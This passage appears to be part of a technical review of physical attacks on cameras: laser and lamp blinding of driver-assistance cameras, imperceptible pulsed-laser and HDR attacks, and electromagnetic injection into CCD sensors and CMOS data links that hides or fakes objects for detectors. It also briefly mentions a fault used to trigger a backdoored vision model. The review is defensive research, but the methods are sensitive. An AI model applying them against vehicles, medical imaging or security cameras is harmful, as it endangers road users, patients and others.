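| Light source | Dark, 0.5 m | Dark, 2 m | 250 lux, 0.5 m | 250 lux, 2 m |
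|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraviolet lamp (365 nm) | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| White lamp | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| Near-infrared lamp (850 nm) | 0.17 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Near-infrared lamps (940 nm) | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

For the red laser, they give a single value of 0.15 and report that distance, power and room light made no difference. The laser made the checkerboard disappear, but they call this partial blinding.

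In the lit room, only the laser and the white lamp had much effect, and at 2 metres the white lamp hardly changed the histogram. Stottelaar's thesis on the same experiments, *Practical cyber-attacks on autonomous vehicles* (2015), concludes that near-infrared lamps could not blind the camera but a cheap, low-power visible laser could.

The low values in the dark room are harder to interpret, because a histogram records how bright the pixels are but not where they are or what they show. At 0 lux the image is almost black, so any lamp changes the histogram greatly without hiding anything. The measure can also miss real harm. If glare covers a distant pedestrian who takes up 1% of the picture, the histogram barely changes.

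The correlation can be erratic. With the 940-nanometre lamps at half a metre in the dark, doubling their power raised it from 0.16 to 0.61, which would suggest that more light made the picture more like the original. The correlation is therefore a sign that the lighting changed, and only the pictures can show whether the camera was blinded.

### Bursts and the delay in exposure control

Automatic exposure and gain control adjust in small steps, so a camera needs time to settle after a sudden change in light. A steady beam blinds the camera by exceeding the range of these controls. Petit and colleagues also proposed an attack with bursts of light, which would exploit the period before the controls settle. They argue that bursts are harder to detect than a constant beam. The light changes in a similar way when a car leaves a tunnel, but gradually enough for the camera to adapt.

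For this test, the researchers hung a black curtain behind the light source to make the camera as sensitive as possible. They switched each light on at full power and measured the correlation between each frame's histogram and the first frame's. They defined "blinding time" as the time from the first drop in correlation to the first rise.

The reported 5.3 seconds comes from the test with the 940-nanometre lamps at half a metre in the dark. It includes the roughly 5 seconds that the lamps were on, and the picture returned to normal 0.3 seconds after they went off. A burst attack would exploit the delay after the lamps go off, which in this test was 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 4 metres.

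The white lamp blinded the camera for 0.37 to 1.67 seconds. These times probably better indicate how long the controls take to adapt to a new light, because Petit and colleagues normally ended a recording once the camera had adapted. A car moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels 5 to 23 metres in that time.

With the near-infrared lamps, times ranged from 1.3 to 6 seconds and had no steady relation to distance. Petit and colleagues state how long the lamps were on only for the 5.3-second case, so readers can't separate lamp time from recovery time in the others. They switched the light on once per test and did not test whether repeated bursts would keep the camera from settling, as the proposed attack requires.

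Petit and colleagues list the laser's blinding time as infinite at both distances they tried, 0.5 and 1 metre. This most likely means the camera's controls could not compensate while the beam was on. Elsewhere, they describe laser blinding as temporary, so the result is not evidence of permanent damage.

### From the laboratory to the road

Petit and colleagues acknowledged that attacking a moving car outdoors would be harder, but they expected similar results. Judging by their own figures, lamps would probably not produce similar results in daylight.

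*They See Me Rollin'* (Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues, 2021) gives light levels of more than 30,000 lux at midday on a clear day and about 400 lux at sunset. Petit and colleagues' lit room, the brighter of their two, was dimmer than sunset, and midday is at least 120 times brighter than that room. A camera that shortens its exposure in proportion to the light would therefore collect at least 120 times less of the lamp's light in each frame at midday than in that room. Even in that room, the lamps had little effect at 2 metres.

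Distance weakens a lamp further. Petit and colleagues write that the number of light sources needed "grows exponentially with the distance" and cite the inverse-square law. The two don't agree. Under the inverse-square law, the number grows with the square of the distance:

$$N(d) = N_0\left(\frac{d}{d_0}\right)^2$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of lamps that suffices at distance $d_0$. Going from 1 metre to 2 takes four times as many lamps, and going from 2 metres to 20 takes 100 times as many. If the number grew exponentially, by a factor of four for every extra metre, going from 2 metres to 20 would take nearly 70 billion times as many. Mistaking the growth for exponential therefore makes long-range attacks with lamps look impossible, although they are only demanding.

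Together, the two corrections mean that an attacker would need about 12,000 times as much lamp power to have the same effect at 20 metres in midday sun as at 2 metres in the lit room. The correction for sunlight doesn't apply at night, so the dark-room results are a better guide to a country road after sunset than to a street at noon.

Lasers differ from other light sources because their beams spread so little. Kraakman (2021) found in a student project, *Inhibition of mobile phone cameras*, that low-power lasers could blind phone cameras in practically all indoor locations and outdoors on overcast days. Blinding a camera is harder in direct sun. According to Köhler and colleagues, blinding a camera in bright surroundings often destroys one area of the picture and leaves much of the rest usable. The attacker also has to keep the beam on a small lens while the car moves, a difficulty that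 doesn't arise in a bench test.

### Yan, Xu and Liu's camera tests

In 2016, Yan, Xu and Liu published *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles*, which covers ultrasonic sensors, radar and cameras. Their abstract describes attacks that caused "blindness and malfunction" in a Tesla Model S. The Tesla results are for the car's ultrasonic sensors and radar, not its camera. For example, radar interference made a detected vehicle disappear from the car's display.

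They tested a separate camera, which they don't name, and recorded only its picture. They placed a calibration board 1 metre in front of it and pointed a visible LED lamp, a red laser or an infrared LED either at the board or directly at the camera.

The visible LED hid the centre of the board when aimed at the board, and blanked out the whole picture when aimed at the camera. The laser had almost no effect when aimed at the board, but it blinded the camera completely for about 3 seconds when aimed at the lens. Yan and colleagues don't say how long the beam was on, so this figure, like the 5.3 seconds, may reflect the length of the exposure more than the camera's recovery time.

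They also moved the laser around to imitate an unsteady hand. This brightened the picture less because the beam spent less time on any one spot, but they report that it could still make image recognition fail. They don't give a recognition rate or name a vision model, so their claim is based on how the picture looked.

In one test, the laser hit the camera from less than half a metre away for a few seconds and left a permanent dark curve in the picture. Yan and colleagues don't give the laser's power, so the result can't be compared with the damage thresholds measured by other researchers.

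The infrared LED had no visible effect, which the researchers attribute to a good filter in the camera. The LED had the same nominal wavelength, 850 nanometres, as one of the lamps that changed the C2-270's picture in the dark. An attack with invisible light may therefore work on one camera and fail on another.

### Pulses too short to notice

A visible laser can give itself away to people nearby. Stein and colleagues tried to avoid this in 2025 by replacing the steady beam with a few very short pulses per frame. The eye averages light over a much longer time than a camera takes to expose one row of pixels, so it perceives only the average:

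$$I_{\text{eye}} = D \, I_{\text{source}}$$

Here $D$ is the duty cycle, the fraction of time the laser is on. Stein and colleagues used an irradiance of about 50 milliwatts per square centimetre while the laser was on. With their shortest pulses, it was on 0.012% of the time, so the average irradiance was about 0.006 milliwatts per square centimetre.

In a rolling-shutter camera, each light pulse reaches every row exposing at that moment and leaves a bright stripe. Köhler and colleagues had already produced such stripes on seven CMOS cameras with a flickering laser. Stein and colleagues chose the pattern of pulses to mislead ResNet-50, the same classifier that Li and colleagues attacked with printed dots. Stein and colleagues' attack was white-box, and they counted any wrong label as a success.

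Researchers filmed a coffee mug with a laptop camera. In 254 trials with the shortest light pulses, the classifier gave a wrong label 85% of the time. Longer pulses raised the rate to nearly 98% but also made the light easier to see.

Stein and colleagues calculated the laser's visibility from earlier research on glare and contrast, without testing whether people could see it. They concluded that an observer would not notice the shortest pulses from more than about 5 degrees off the camera's axis, or the longer pulses from more than about 15 degrees. Someone looking almost straight into the beam might still see it.

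The paper's two thresholds for dazzling a camera can't both be right. The first is an average of at least 50 milliwatts per square centimetre during each row's exposure, and the second, for short pulses, is a peak of at least 0.1 milliwatts. A peak can't be lower than the average, and the first figure fits the laser described in the paper, so the second number or its unit is probably a misprint.

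Stein and colleagues worked without ambient light because a laser is hardest to hide in the dark. But darkness also helped each pulse cover more of the picture. In dim light, a camera exposes each row for longer, so more rows overlap and each pulse makes a wider stripe. A pulse covered 37 rows in their tests, so four pulses could cover about a fifth of the picture. Köhler and colleagues measured an exposure of 32 microseconds for a surveillance camera on a sunny day, about as long as a typical sensor takes to read one row. At that setting, a very short pulse would affect only one or two rows. The 85% result is therefore for one mug in a dark room, and a driving camera in sunlight would be a much harder target.

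Pulses can also interfere with a camera's high dynamic range (HDR) mode, which is used for scenes with both very bright and very dark areas. In this mode, many cameras take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) used pulsed light that reached some of these exposures more than others. The merging software is designed for constant lighting, so it can badly distort the picture when the light changes between exposures.

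Domeke and colleagues tested pulsed light on eight cameras, and the effects ranged from darkening to overexposure. On a Wyze home security camera, steady light brightened the picture, but pulsed light left it darker than it had been with no light at all. Extreme darkening affected 50% of frames on an iPhone 16 Pro and 34% on the Wyze camera. The researchers' simulations suggest that the attack, like most attacks in this section, works best at short range and in low light. It does not work on cameras that capture the bright and dark parts of a scene at the same time.

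### Did the driving system warn, slow down or carry on?

A blinded camera is less dangerous if the system notices and alerts the driver. Petit and colleagues tested whether the C2-270 would do this by playing dashboard footage on a tablet in front of the camera while a simulator supplied a speed of 130 kilometres an hour. The system's display showed the vehicle ahead when the laser was off, but went blank when it was on. The C2-270 did not report a fault, so a driver could easily mistake the blank display for an empty road.

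Köhler and colleagues simulated a car that brakes automatically. They recorded laser stripes with a real camera and overlaid them on the images the car received as a pedestrian or cyclist crossed its path. They ran each scenario 50 times without the attack, then repeated it with the stripes. The car used either the Faster R-CNN object detector or SSD, which is faster but less accurate.

| Who crosses | Detector | Collisions without stripes | Collisions with stripes |
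|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Faster R-CNN | 5% | 47% |
| Pedestrian | SSD | 5% | 67% |
| Cyclist | Faster R-CNN | 0% | 97% |
| Cyclist | SSD | 15% | 65% |

The car slowed as soon as the person started to move when there were no stripes, but with the stripes it carried on for a noticeable time before braking. Faster R-CNN, the more accurate detector, did better than SSD with the pedestrian but much worse with the cyclist, so it did not reliably protect the car.

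The simulated car also had lidar, but its software used it only to locate the car. A car that also used lidar to detect obstacles might have stopped in time. The collision rates therefore show what can happen when a car depends on one camera to see people, and do not apply to every self-driving car.

In *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers also used a laser to blind the depth camera of a real vehicle, a small research car called the QCar, as it drove itself. They aimed to impair its obstacle detection and braking. To help develop automatic detection of such attacks, they logged when the laser was on and matched this to the vehicle's data.

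Domeke and colleagues tested the comma 3X, a camera unit that runs the open-source driver-assistance software OpenPilot. This setup was closer to an ordinary car's, though the unit was stationary during the outdoor tests. The pulsed light severely darkened the area around a traffic cone in 23% of frames and reduced the contrast between the cone and its background by up to 91%.

In runs without the attack, OpenPilot's display showed either a green planned path or a red blocked one, but during the attack it showed neither. Domeke and colleagues don't claim to know which part of the software failed. The missing path doesn't amount to a warning, because the driver has to notice that it has gone. Because nothing was moving, the test can't show whether the car would have braked, handed control to the driver or driven on.

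The Wyze camera's built-in low-visibility reaction came on in all ten trials with pulsed light and in none of the trials with steady or randomly flashing light, so even an inexpensive home camera can detect some forms of blinding.

Ordinary traffic can produce a milder form of the same problem. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (*PaniCar*, 2025) used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a car with flashing emergency lights. With the lights off, the detectors they tested recognised the car with a steady confidence above 0.9. With the lights on, the confidence of three detectors fluctuated and at times fell below 0.4. In one pair of frames, SSD's confidence dropped from 0.98 to 0.03.

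Feldman and colleagues found the effect in footage from all seven driver-assistance systems they tried, mainly in the dark. They report that adding software to track objects from frame to frame did not solve the problem, though such software might be expected to fill the gaps because the confidence recovers between flashes.

Feldman and colleagues started from 16 crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged had hit parked emergency vehicles. Investigators named driver distraction as a primary cause, and the cameras' role is still unknown. The researchers ran open-source detectors on video recorded by a Tesla camera because they had no access to Tesla's own detectors, and they warn that the results may not explain how a Tesla behaves.

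When Feldman and colleagues reported their findings, Tesla replied that its bug bounty programme, which pays people who report security flaws, did not cover adversarial changes to the environment. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, said it knew of driver-assistance systems that had failed to respond properly to flashing emergency lights in some circumstances. It did not say whether the cameras, the detectors or the driving software were at fault.

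## Electromagnetic injection into CCD sensors

An attacker can control the picture far more precisely by injecting false voltages than by injecting light, at least on a CCD sensor. Köhler and colleagues injected voltages to write a legible logo into a CCD camera's picture of a dark box. In *GhostShot*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) later added coloured images, including false flames, to pictures taken in ordinary light.

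### Wires as unintended antennas

When a radio wave passes a piece of metal, its oscillating electric and magnetic fields push electrons back and forth, producing a small alternating voltage. A radio antenna is designed to use this effect, but it can also occur in any cable or circuit track. If the track carries a camera's picture signal, the new voltage adds to it, and the circuits further along process the combined voltage as the picture signal.

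*SoK*, a 2026 survey of more than 80 studies of deliberate electromagnetic interference, expresses this as a sum:

$$V(t) = V_{\text{true}}(t) + T\big(V_{\text{adv}}(t)\big)$$

Here $V_{\text{true}}$ is the voltage the camera should measure at time $t$, and $V_{\text{adv}}$ is the signal the attacker sends. The function $T$ describes how much of that signal gets into the circuit, which depends on the signal's frequency, the antenna's distance and orientation, and the camera's casing.

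A conductor responds strongly near its resonant frequencies and weakly at others. These frequencies depend on the shape of the circuit and are hard to calculate. Köhler and colleagues tested two CCD cameras. One responded to a wide range of frequencies and the other only to a narrow range, so a signal that disrupts one camera may not affect another.

More power induces a larger voltage, but too much can spoil the attack. Ren and colleagues found that an overly strong signal could overexpose the picture or interrupt the camera's communication. Zhang and colleagues warn that it could also burn out components.

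The received power falls quickly with distance. Both CCD teams estimate it with the Friis equation, a standard formula for radio links:

$$P_r = P_t\,G_t\,G_r\left(\frac{\lambda}{4\pi d}\right)^2$$

$P_t$ is the transmitted power, $\lambda$ the wavelength and $d$ the distance. $G_t$ measures how well the antenna directs energy towards the camera, and $G_r$ measures how well the camera's wiring picks it up. Received power falls with the square of the distance, so going from 7 centimetres, the distance at which Ren and colleagues tested recognition software, to 10 metres would take about 20,000 times the power with the same antenna.

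That figure is only a rough guide, because the formula does not strictly apply very close to an antenna. The waves in GhostShot were about 3 to 7 metres long, and all the tests took place within 1 metre. Ren and colleagues found that the power they needed grew roughly with the square of the distance over this range, but they did not test this at 10 metres.

The antenna's orientation matters because antennas send more energy in some directions than in others. In one test by Köhler and colleagues, the injected noise was stronger at 20 centimetres than at 10, which they attribute to a change in the antenna's angle. According to *SoK*, this sensitivity to position often limits precise attacks to stationary targets.

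### How a timed voltage changes one pixel

A CCD reads out its pixels one at a time, so an attacker can alter a particular pixel by timing the injected signal. The sensor in the main camera used by Köhler and colleagues read out 36 million pixels a second, or one about every 28 nanoseconds. A voltage that lasts only that long changes one pixel without affecting its neighbours. An attacker who varies the signal's strength at the same rate can write an image pixel by pixel, in the order the sensor reads them.

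Köhler and colleagues describe the brightness $Y$ of an attacked pixel as

$$Y = \alpha\,(C_l + C_m)$$

where $C_l$ is the charge from light, $C_m$ is the charge the attacker adds and $\alpha$ is the gain of the amplifier. Suppose the attacker adds 20 units to a pixel. With a gain of 1, the pixel becomes 20 levels brighter. With a gain of 4, which a camera might choose in a dim room, it becomes 80 levels brighter.

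Higher gain doesn't always help the attacker, though. In the tests, the highest setting produced less injected noise than a slightly lower one. The camera's own noise had already saturated some pixels, so the attack could not brighten them further.

To control the picture, the attacker has to match the signal to the rate at which the sensor reads its pixels. If the signal is slightly too fast or too slow, the pattern drifts from frame to frame and its colours change. The camera's published specifications often list the correct rate.

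The attacker also has to know when each frame begins. Otherwise, the pattern lands in a random place and may start in one frame and finish in the next. Even an error of one pixel changes the colour, because a voltage meant for a green pixel will brighten a red or blue neighbour instead.

Köhler and colleagues assumed that an attacker could not see the camera's output and would have to do without this synchronisation. Ren and colleagues obtained it from the electromagnetic signals that a working camera emits, which reveal when each frame and row starts and ends. *SoK* notes that such signals are weak, so an attacker often has to be close to the camera to use them.

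### A logo and a barcode

In a peer-reviewed 2022 paper, Köhler and colleagues tested an industrial camera with a digital output and an analogue camera of a kind found in older surveillance systems and cheap drones. They placed each camera in a box that blocked light and stray radio signals, usually with the antenna 3 centimetres from the camera. The transmitter's maximum output was 100 milliwatts, about the same as a home Wi-Fi router's.

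The structural similarity index, used here to compare frames, is 1 for identical pictures and falls as they become less alike. At the most effective frequency, it fell below 0.4 for both cameras. Part of this drop came from noise, because the cameras had raised their gain in the dark. The noise kept the index below 0.8 even at frequencies where the attack had no effect.

The interference disappeared when the cameras were switched off. Köhler and colleagues take this as evidence that the signal did not enter through the cables or the device that digitised the analogue video, but the test can't show which part of the camera picked it up.

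The box limited the tests to 50 centimetres. Köhler and colleagues concluded that 100 milliwatts would not noticeably distort the picture from further away, even with high gain, but that a stronger transmitter or a more directional antenna could extend the range.

To test precision, the researchers injected the logo of Cyber Security Oxford into the industrial camera's picture. Google's image-recognition service read the words correctly. However, the scene was dark, the gain was at its maximum and they could not choose where the logo appeared. They showed that an attacker can inject fine detail, but not change a particular pixel.

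The barcode test was closer to practical use and did not need this precision. Köhler and colleagues put a lamp and a cardboard box with two barcodes in front of the industrial camera and chose settings suited to a warehouse. For each setting, they ran barcode-reading software on 500 normal frames and 500 frames with injected random noise.

With adequate exposure, the software read the codes in more than 99% of normal frames. At the setting most favourable to the attacker, the barely visible noise cut this to 1%. Longer exposures weakened the attack because they increased the contrast between the bars and the background.

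A scanner needs to read each code only once, so its success rate per parcel is higher than its success rate per frame. With a 1% success rate per frame at 30 frames a second, it would read about a quarter of the parcels that stayed in view for one second, if the frames were independent. Missing the rest would still bring an automated sorting line close to a halt.

### Darker pixels and colour

Ren and colleagues found that electromagnetic injection can darken pixels as well as brighten them. Köhler and colleagues had believed that an attacker could only brighten pixels, which would make it hard to add a recognisable image to a bright scene.

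The injected wave alternates between positive and negative voltage, but the camera reads each pixel only once, and the wave may complete several cycles between readings. If each reading falls at the same point in the cycle, the wave acts like a constant voltage, much as a spinning wheel can seem to stand still on film. This effect is called aliasing. Readings near the crest brighten the pixels and those near the trough darken them, so the attacker can choose either effect by shifting the wave's phase, or position in its cycle.

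In one test, Ren and colleagues wrote dark letters with an average brightness of 120 on a background of 181, on a scale from 0 to 255. An attacker can't brighten a pixel that is already at 255 or darken one that is already at 0.

For colour, they used a wave that switches sign from one reading to the next. At pixel number $n$ in a row, the injection then adds

$$a_n = (-1)^n\,V\sin\varphi$$

where $V$ is the strength of the wave and $\varphi$ its phase. In a row of alternating red and green pixels, this raises the red values and lowers the green ones, or the reverse. Suppose a grey wall gives a reading of 100 at every pixel and the injection adds or subtracts 40. The red pixels become 140 and the green ones in the same row 60, so the wall looks reddish. The attacker can adjust the rows of green and blue pixels separately.

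This gives the attacker two adjustments for three colours. Ren and colleagues could produce every hue, but only in strong shades, because they could not control saturation. They also could not combine coloured and black-and-white patterns in one injection, because the two need different frequencies.

### Fifteen cameras, mostly at close range

In GhostShot, Ren and colleagues tested nine analogue surveillance cameras and six digital cameras, all in their original metal cases. The attack worked even though a metal case normally weakens interference. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) describes these cameras as having no housings, which contradicts the original paper.

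The published results list colour injection for all 15 cameras but black-and-white injection for only 10, so the conference slides by Ren and colleagues report success with "color or monochrome" injection on the 15. The analogue cameras were more susceptible, as the attack could brighten their pixels by 114 to 156 levels, compared with 41 to 103 for the digital ones.

Ren and colleagues measured the injected brightness at distances of up to 60 centimetres and found that it weakened steadily with distance. With a directional antenna, they reached 1 metre. Their amplifier was rated at 100 watts, a thousand times the maximum output in the tests by Köhler and colleagues, so the longer range doesn't show that their method reaches further at the same power.

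### Success rates by task

Ren and colleagues tested whether the injected images could mislead software by pointing a camera at pictures on a monitor, with the antenna 7 centimetres away. In the cancer and fire tests, they tried to add a false tumour or fire to half of the pictures and to use stripes to hide a real one in the other half.

| Task | Pictures or codes | Result without injection | Result with injection |
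|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing cancer from tissue images | 100 healthy, 100 cancerous | 66% correct | 40% correct |
| Detecting fire, with two models on two datasets | 100 with fire and 100 without, per dataset | 77% to 83% correct | 15% to 21% correct |
| Reading injected QR codes | 3 codes, more than 10 scanning systems | Not applicable | All systems read the codes |
| Detecting injected cars at night, with three models | 60 backgrounds | Not reported | 97% to 100% detected |
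| Detecting injected people at night, with three models | 60 backgrounds | Not reported | 100% detected |

The fire results are the most convincing, because both models worked fairly well before the attack and were usually wrong during it. The cancer model was weak even without interference, classifying 66% of the images correctly when guessing would get half right. The published rates imply that it wrongly reported cancer in about 28 of the 100 healthy images before the attack and about 56 during it, so the false tumours failed to mislead it in more than 40% of cases.

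The night scenes suited the attacker because a dark background leaves plenty of room to brighten pixels. Ren and colleagues did not report how often the three models detected cars or people in the same backgrounds without injection. They also did not test whether the attack could hide a real car or person at night.

All these results come from one analogue camera. Ren and colleagues call it representative, but it showed the largest increase and the largest decrease in brightness of all 15 cameras. The success rates would probably be lower on most of the digital cameras, where the attack had less than half as much effect on brightness.

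They also showed 40 people a mix of real and falsified pictures. The participants judged 58% of them correctly, little better than guessing, and missed 54% of the fakes. They missed 85% of the fake tissue images, perhaps because most people don't know what healthy tissue looks like. The study doesn't show whether a pathologist would do better. In a separate demonstration, the researchers injected a false cancer pattern into kidney-tissue images from two microscopes with CCD cameras, but gave no success rate.

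Fitzsimmons and Czajka summarise another team's attack on five CCD sensors, which achieved success rates of up to 99% against four widely used classifiers and detectors. Together with the 15 cameras in GhostShot, this makes it unlikely that the two cameras Köhler and colleagues chose were unusually vulnerable.

### What CCD results mean when most cameras use CMOS

Köhler and colleagues repeated their frequency test on two CMOS cameras (a webcam and a surveillance camera) and could not inject a signal into either. They concluded that the vulnerability came from CCD architecture, though they did not rule out other electromagnetic attacks on CMOS sensors. Ren and colleagues also saw nothing similar in CMOS cameras, but left the question for further study.

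Later experiments show that electromagnetic injection also affects CMOS cameras. Zhang and colleagues produced their rainbow-like bands on a CMOS sensor, and Jiang and colleagues corrupted whole rows of the image on its way to the processor. Fitzsimmons and Czajka held a loop of wire no more than 3 centimetres from an unmodified phone, adding coloured lines to its pictures that disrupted face recognition. But none of these teams could insert a chosen object into the image. The injected cars and people in GhostShot are therefore weak evidence of a danger to road vehicles, which rarely use CCDs.

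The results matter more in fields that still use CCDs. Besides astronomy and military surveillance, these include medical microscopy, factory inspection, barcode scanning in warehouses and some older security and fire-monitoring systems. Ren and colleagues cite a forecast that the CCD market will reach 20.5 billion dollars by 2030, but sales figures don't show how many vulnerable cameras are in use.

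A warehouse scanner or laboratory microscope stays in one place, and employees or visitors may be able to leave a device beside it, so an attack that works within a metre is realistic. Telescopes and military cameras are usually harder to approach, and Köhler and colleagues acknowledge that such specialised equipment may be better protected than the commercial cameras they tested. Attacking such equipment from a safe distance would require a much longer range. A common claim is that stronger attack equipment can provide this range, but *SoK* describes the claim as largely unverified.

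## Electromagnetic injection into CMOS cameras and their data cables

For almost a decade, owners of webcams, hobbyist cameras and phones, including the iPhone 5, reported purple horizontal stripes across their pictures, and some suspected stray interference. In 2023, Jiang and colleagues traced such stripes to rows of the image being lost on the way to the processor, and showed that an attacker can cause this loss.

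### How a row goes missing

Jiang and colleagues first tested where the interference entered. They connected a CMOS camera module to a Raspberry Pi, a small, low-cost computer, and held a magnetic probe over three parts of the set-up in turn, shielding the other two each time. Stripes appeared only when the probe was over the line that carries the image data.

The line's paired wires cancel interference only if it reaches both equally, and in practice they picked up different amounts. If one wire is at +0.1 volts and the other at −0.1 volts, the difference is +0.2 volts. Interference that adds 0.5 volts to both wires leaves that difference unchanged, but if it adds 0.5 volts to the first and 0.8 volts to the second, the difference becomes −0.1 volts and the receiver reads the opposite bit.

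According to *SoK*, the survey of electromagnetic attacks, fast links such as MIPI CSI-2 are generally harder to attack than slow ones because the attacker needs finer timing. But an attacker who only wants to remove an image row doesn't have to choose which bits change, since any damage that the receiver detects and can't repair is enough.

Each row carries a checksum, and the Raspberry Pi's receiver discards any row that fails the check. It writes the next good row in its place, so the later rows all move up without leaving a gap. The engineers who write the receiver's software confirmed this to Jiang and colleagues.

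The researchers also found many transmission errors in the computer's log, and a raw image file shrank from 384,000 bytes to 380,928, which confirms that data was lost. The full image had 480 rows of 800 bytes each. The missing 3,072 bytes are not a multiple of 800, so the exact number of lost rows can't be calculated from the file size.

### Six rows with one removed

The table shows what happens to a six-row Bayer mosaic when the receiver discards row 2. B, G and R stand for pixels under blue, green and red filters.

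| Position in the picture | Filters the processor assumes | Row that ends up there | How the processor reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B G B G B G | Row 1: B G B G B G | Correctly |
| 2 | G R G R G R | Row 3: B G B G B G | Blue as green, green as red |
| 3 | B G B G B G | Row 4: G R G R G R | Green as blue, red as green |
| 4 | G R G R G R | Row 5: B G B G B G | Blue as green, green as red |
| 5 | B G B G B G | Row 6: G R G R G R | Green as blue, red as green |
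| 6 | G R G R G R | None | Old data, usually from the previous frame |

Suppose the scene below the missing row is a green hedge, with raw values of 60 for red, 140 for green and 50 for blue. The processor reads the green value of 140 as both red and blue, and reads the red and blue values of 60 and 50 as green, so the hedge appears purple. A stop sign with values of 200 for red and 40 for green and blue appears green, because the processor reads its red pixels as green.

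Jiang and colleagues saw the same changes on a colour chart. The greys stayed grey because their red, green and blue values were equal. In most scenes, the raw green values are higher than the red and blue ones, so the stripes are usually purple.

A second missing row ends the stripe. If row 5 of the mosaic also fails its check, row 6 moves into position 4. Rows 4 and 6 have the same filter pattern, so the colours are correct from there on. The stripe's width depends on the distance between the two missing rows. Losing three or five consecutive rows affects colour in the same way as losing one, while losing two or four leaves the colours correct.

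Interference sent at random moments produced stripes in random places. Jiang and colleagues picked up the camera's electromagnetic emissions and used them to time short bursts to match the frames, which let them choose where a stripe began, how wide it was and how many stripes crossed the picture. Ren and colleagues later picked up emissions from CCD cameras too.

### Why losing many rows joins two frames

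The Raspberry Pi doesn't clear the memory for a picture before it writes a new frame there. If 100 of the 480 rows go missing, the other 380 fill the top of the picture and the bottom 100 still hold rows from an earlier frame, so the picture keeps its normal height.

Interference can also fill the bottom of a picture with rows from the next frame. This happens when it destroys some of the current frame's rows and the packet that marks the frame's end, so the receiver continues into the next frame.

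When only a few rows are lost, the join is hard to see because consecutive frames are nearly identical. Larger losses can cut a person out of the picture or show the same person twice. If 100 rows are lost, someone standing near the bottom moves up by 100 rows but may also remain in the old rows underneath. In examples by Jiang and colleagues, joined frames made people disappear from a face detector's results in some pictures and reappear in others. The researchers kept the bursts short in their main tests to avoid visible joins, so their success rates mostly reflect the effect of the coloured stripes.

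### Eight cameras, mostly within a few centimetres

Jiang and colleagues produced both stripes and joined frames in all eight cameras they tested. Three were camera modules on small hobbyist computers. The others were sealed consumer products: two dashcams, a home security camera, a door-entry camera and a Google Pixel phone. They examined the receiver's software only on the Raspberry Pi. The similar stripes suggest, but do not confirm, that the other seven cameras handle damaged rows in much the same way.

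The abstract's distance of "up to 30 cm" applies to only one of the eight cameras, the Raspberry Pi's, which the researchers attacked from that distance in a separate test with a directional antenna. The maximum distances listed for the individual cameras range from 15 to 82 millimetres, with the phone's at 18 millimetres.

To measure the effect on vision software, the researchers pointed cameras at a monitor showing 100 street scenes or 100 pictures of people, and injected one stripe at varying positions and widths. The table gives averages over three cameras for each model.

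| Model | At least one error | Something hidden | Something created | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (objects) | 82.7% | 69.4% | 41.4% | 16.5% |
| YOLOv4 (objects) | 85.7% | 69.4% | 50.9% | 23.4% |
| YOLOv5 (objects) | 93.4% | 78.5% | 67.4% | 28.9% |
| Faster R-CNN (objects) | 98.5% | 91.5% | 80.4% | 42.4% |
| Facenet (faces) | 80.4% | 64.7% | 15.7% | Not applicable |
| RetinaFace (faces) | 76.3% | 62.1% | 14.3% | Not applicable |

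The maximum success rates given in the abstract, 98.5% for objects and 80.4% for faces, are for the most vulnerable model of each kind. The average over the four object detectors is about 90%. On average, the stripe hid at least one object in 77% of attacks, created one in 60% and changed a label in 28%. For faces, it hid at least one in 63% of attacks and created one in 15%.

Even the averages are based on a weak definition of success, because the attacks were untargeted and any change to any object counted. If the detector missed one distant van in a street scene with 15 cars, the attack succeeded. A detector's results can also change slightly between two ordinary photographs of the same screen. Jiang and colleagues give no error rate for such pairs, so some of the successes may have had nothing to do with the stripe.

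Adding more stripes made little difference. In one series of tests, the success rate was 93.1% with one stripe and 97.3% with ten.

The researchers also tried targeted attacks. They simulated stripes on recorded pictures, searched for the most effective positions and widths, and reproduced the chosen stripes on a real camera. In the three successes they show, the detector missed a truck, detected a person who wasn't there, and identified a traffic light as a stop sign. They don't say how many attempts failed. They report that the camera's changing exposure sometimes gave the real stripes a different colour from the simulated ones, which could change the detector's output. An attacker outside a laboratory would also need to see the camera's pictures, which the untargeted attack doesn't require.

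Finally, the researchers stuck a small battery-powered device to the back of a dashcam in a vehicle and ran the dashcam's pictures through Faster R-CNN. The device caused Faster R-CNN to miss cars, detect a person and a train that weren't there, and classify a car as a boat. This shows that the attack can work outside the laboratory, but the researchers give no success rate, and the dashcam did not control the vehicle.

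### Faults injected through a wire

In 2021, Tatsuya Oyama and colleagues attacked the same kind of link by connecting directly to the MIPI lines. Jiang and colleagues point out that this requires access to wiring that a camera's casing normally protects.

Oyama and colleagues also used the faults for a different purpose, to trigger a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a vision model and that stays inactive until a particular pattern appears. The attacker therefore has to tamper with the model as well as the camera, but the fault only has to produce a pattern the model has already learned, whereas a stripe from GlitchHiker has to confuse an unaltered model.

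### Noise that passes the error check

In a 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues attacked four CMOS sensors connected to a Raspberry Pi. They again produced coloured stripes, along with scattered bright or coloured dots. With the sensors covered, so that every pixel should have been dark, the highest raw value in a picture averaged about 51 without interference and 680 with it.

These dots more likely come from interference that reached the sensor itself and altered values before the sensor calculated the checksum than from interference on the data link. Zhang and colleagues describe the conductors between the sensor and the processor as the entry point, but the receiver should discard rows that change on that link, and missing rows can't explain the dots. One antenna may therefore interfere with both the sensor and the link at once.

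The effect faded quickly with distance. At 20 centimetres, Zhang and colleagues saw no stripes, and the covered pixels looked the same as without an attack. Their amplifier usually supplied 3 watts, while Jiang and colleagues had amplifiers rated at 50 and 100 watts, so the distances in the two studies aren't directly comparable.

Zhang and colleagues tested cables from 16 centimetres to 1 metre long, and the interference had the weakest effect on the longest. This makes it hard to predict the effect in a car, where the link can be several metres long and uses different hardware.

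### Rainbow bands

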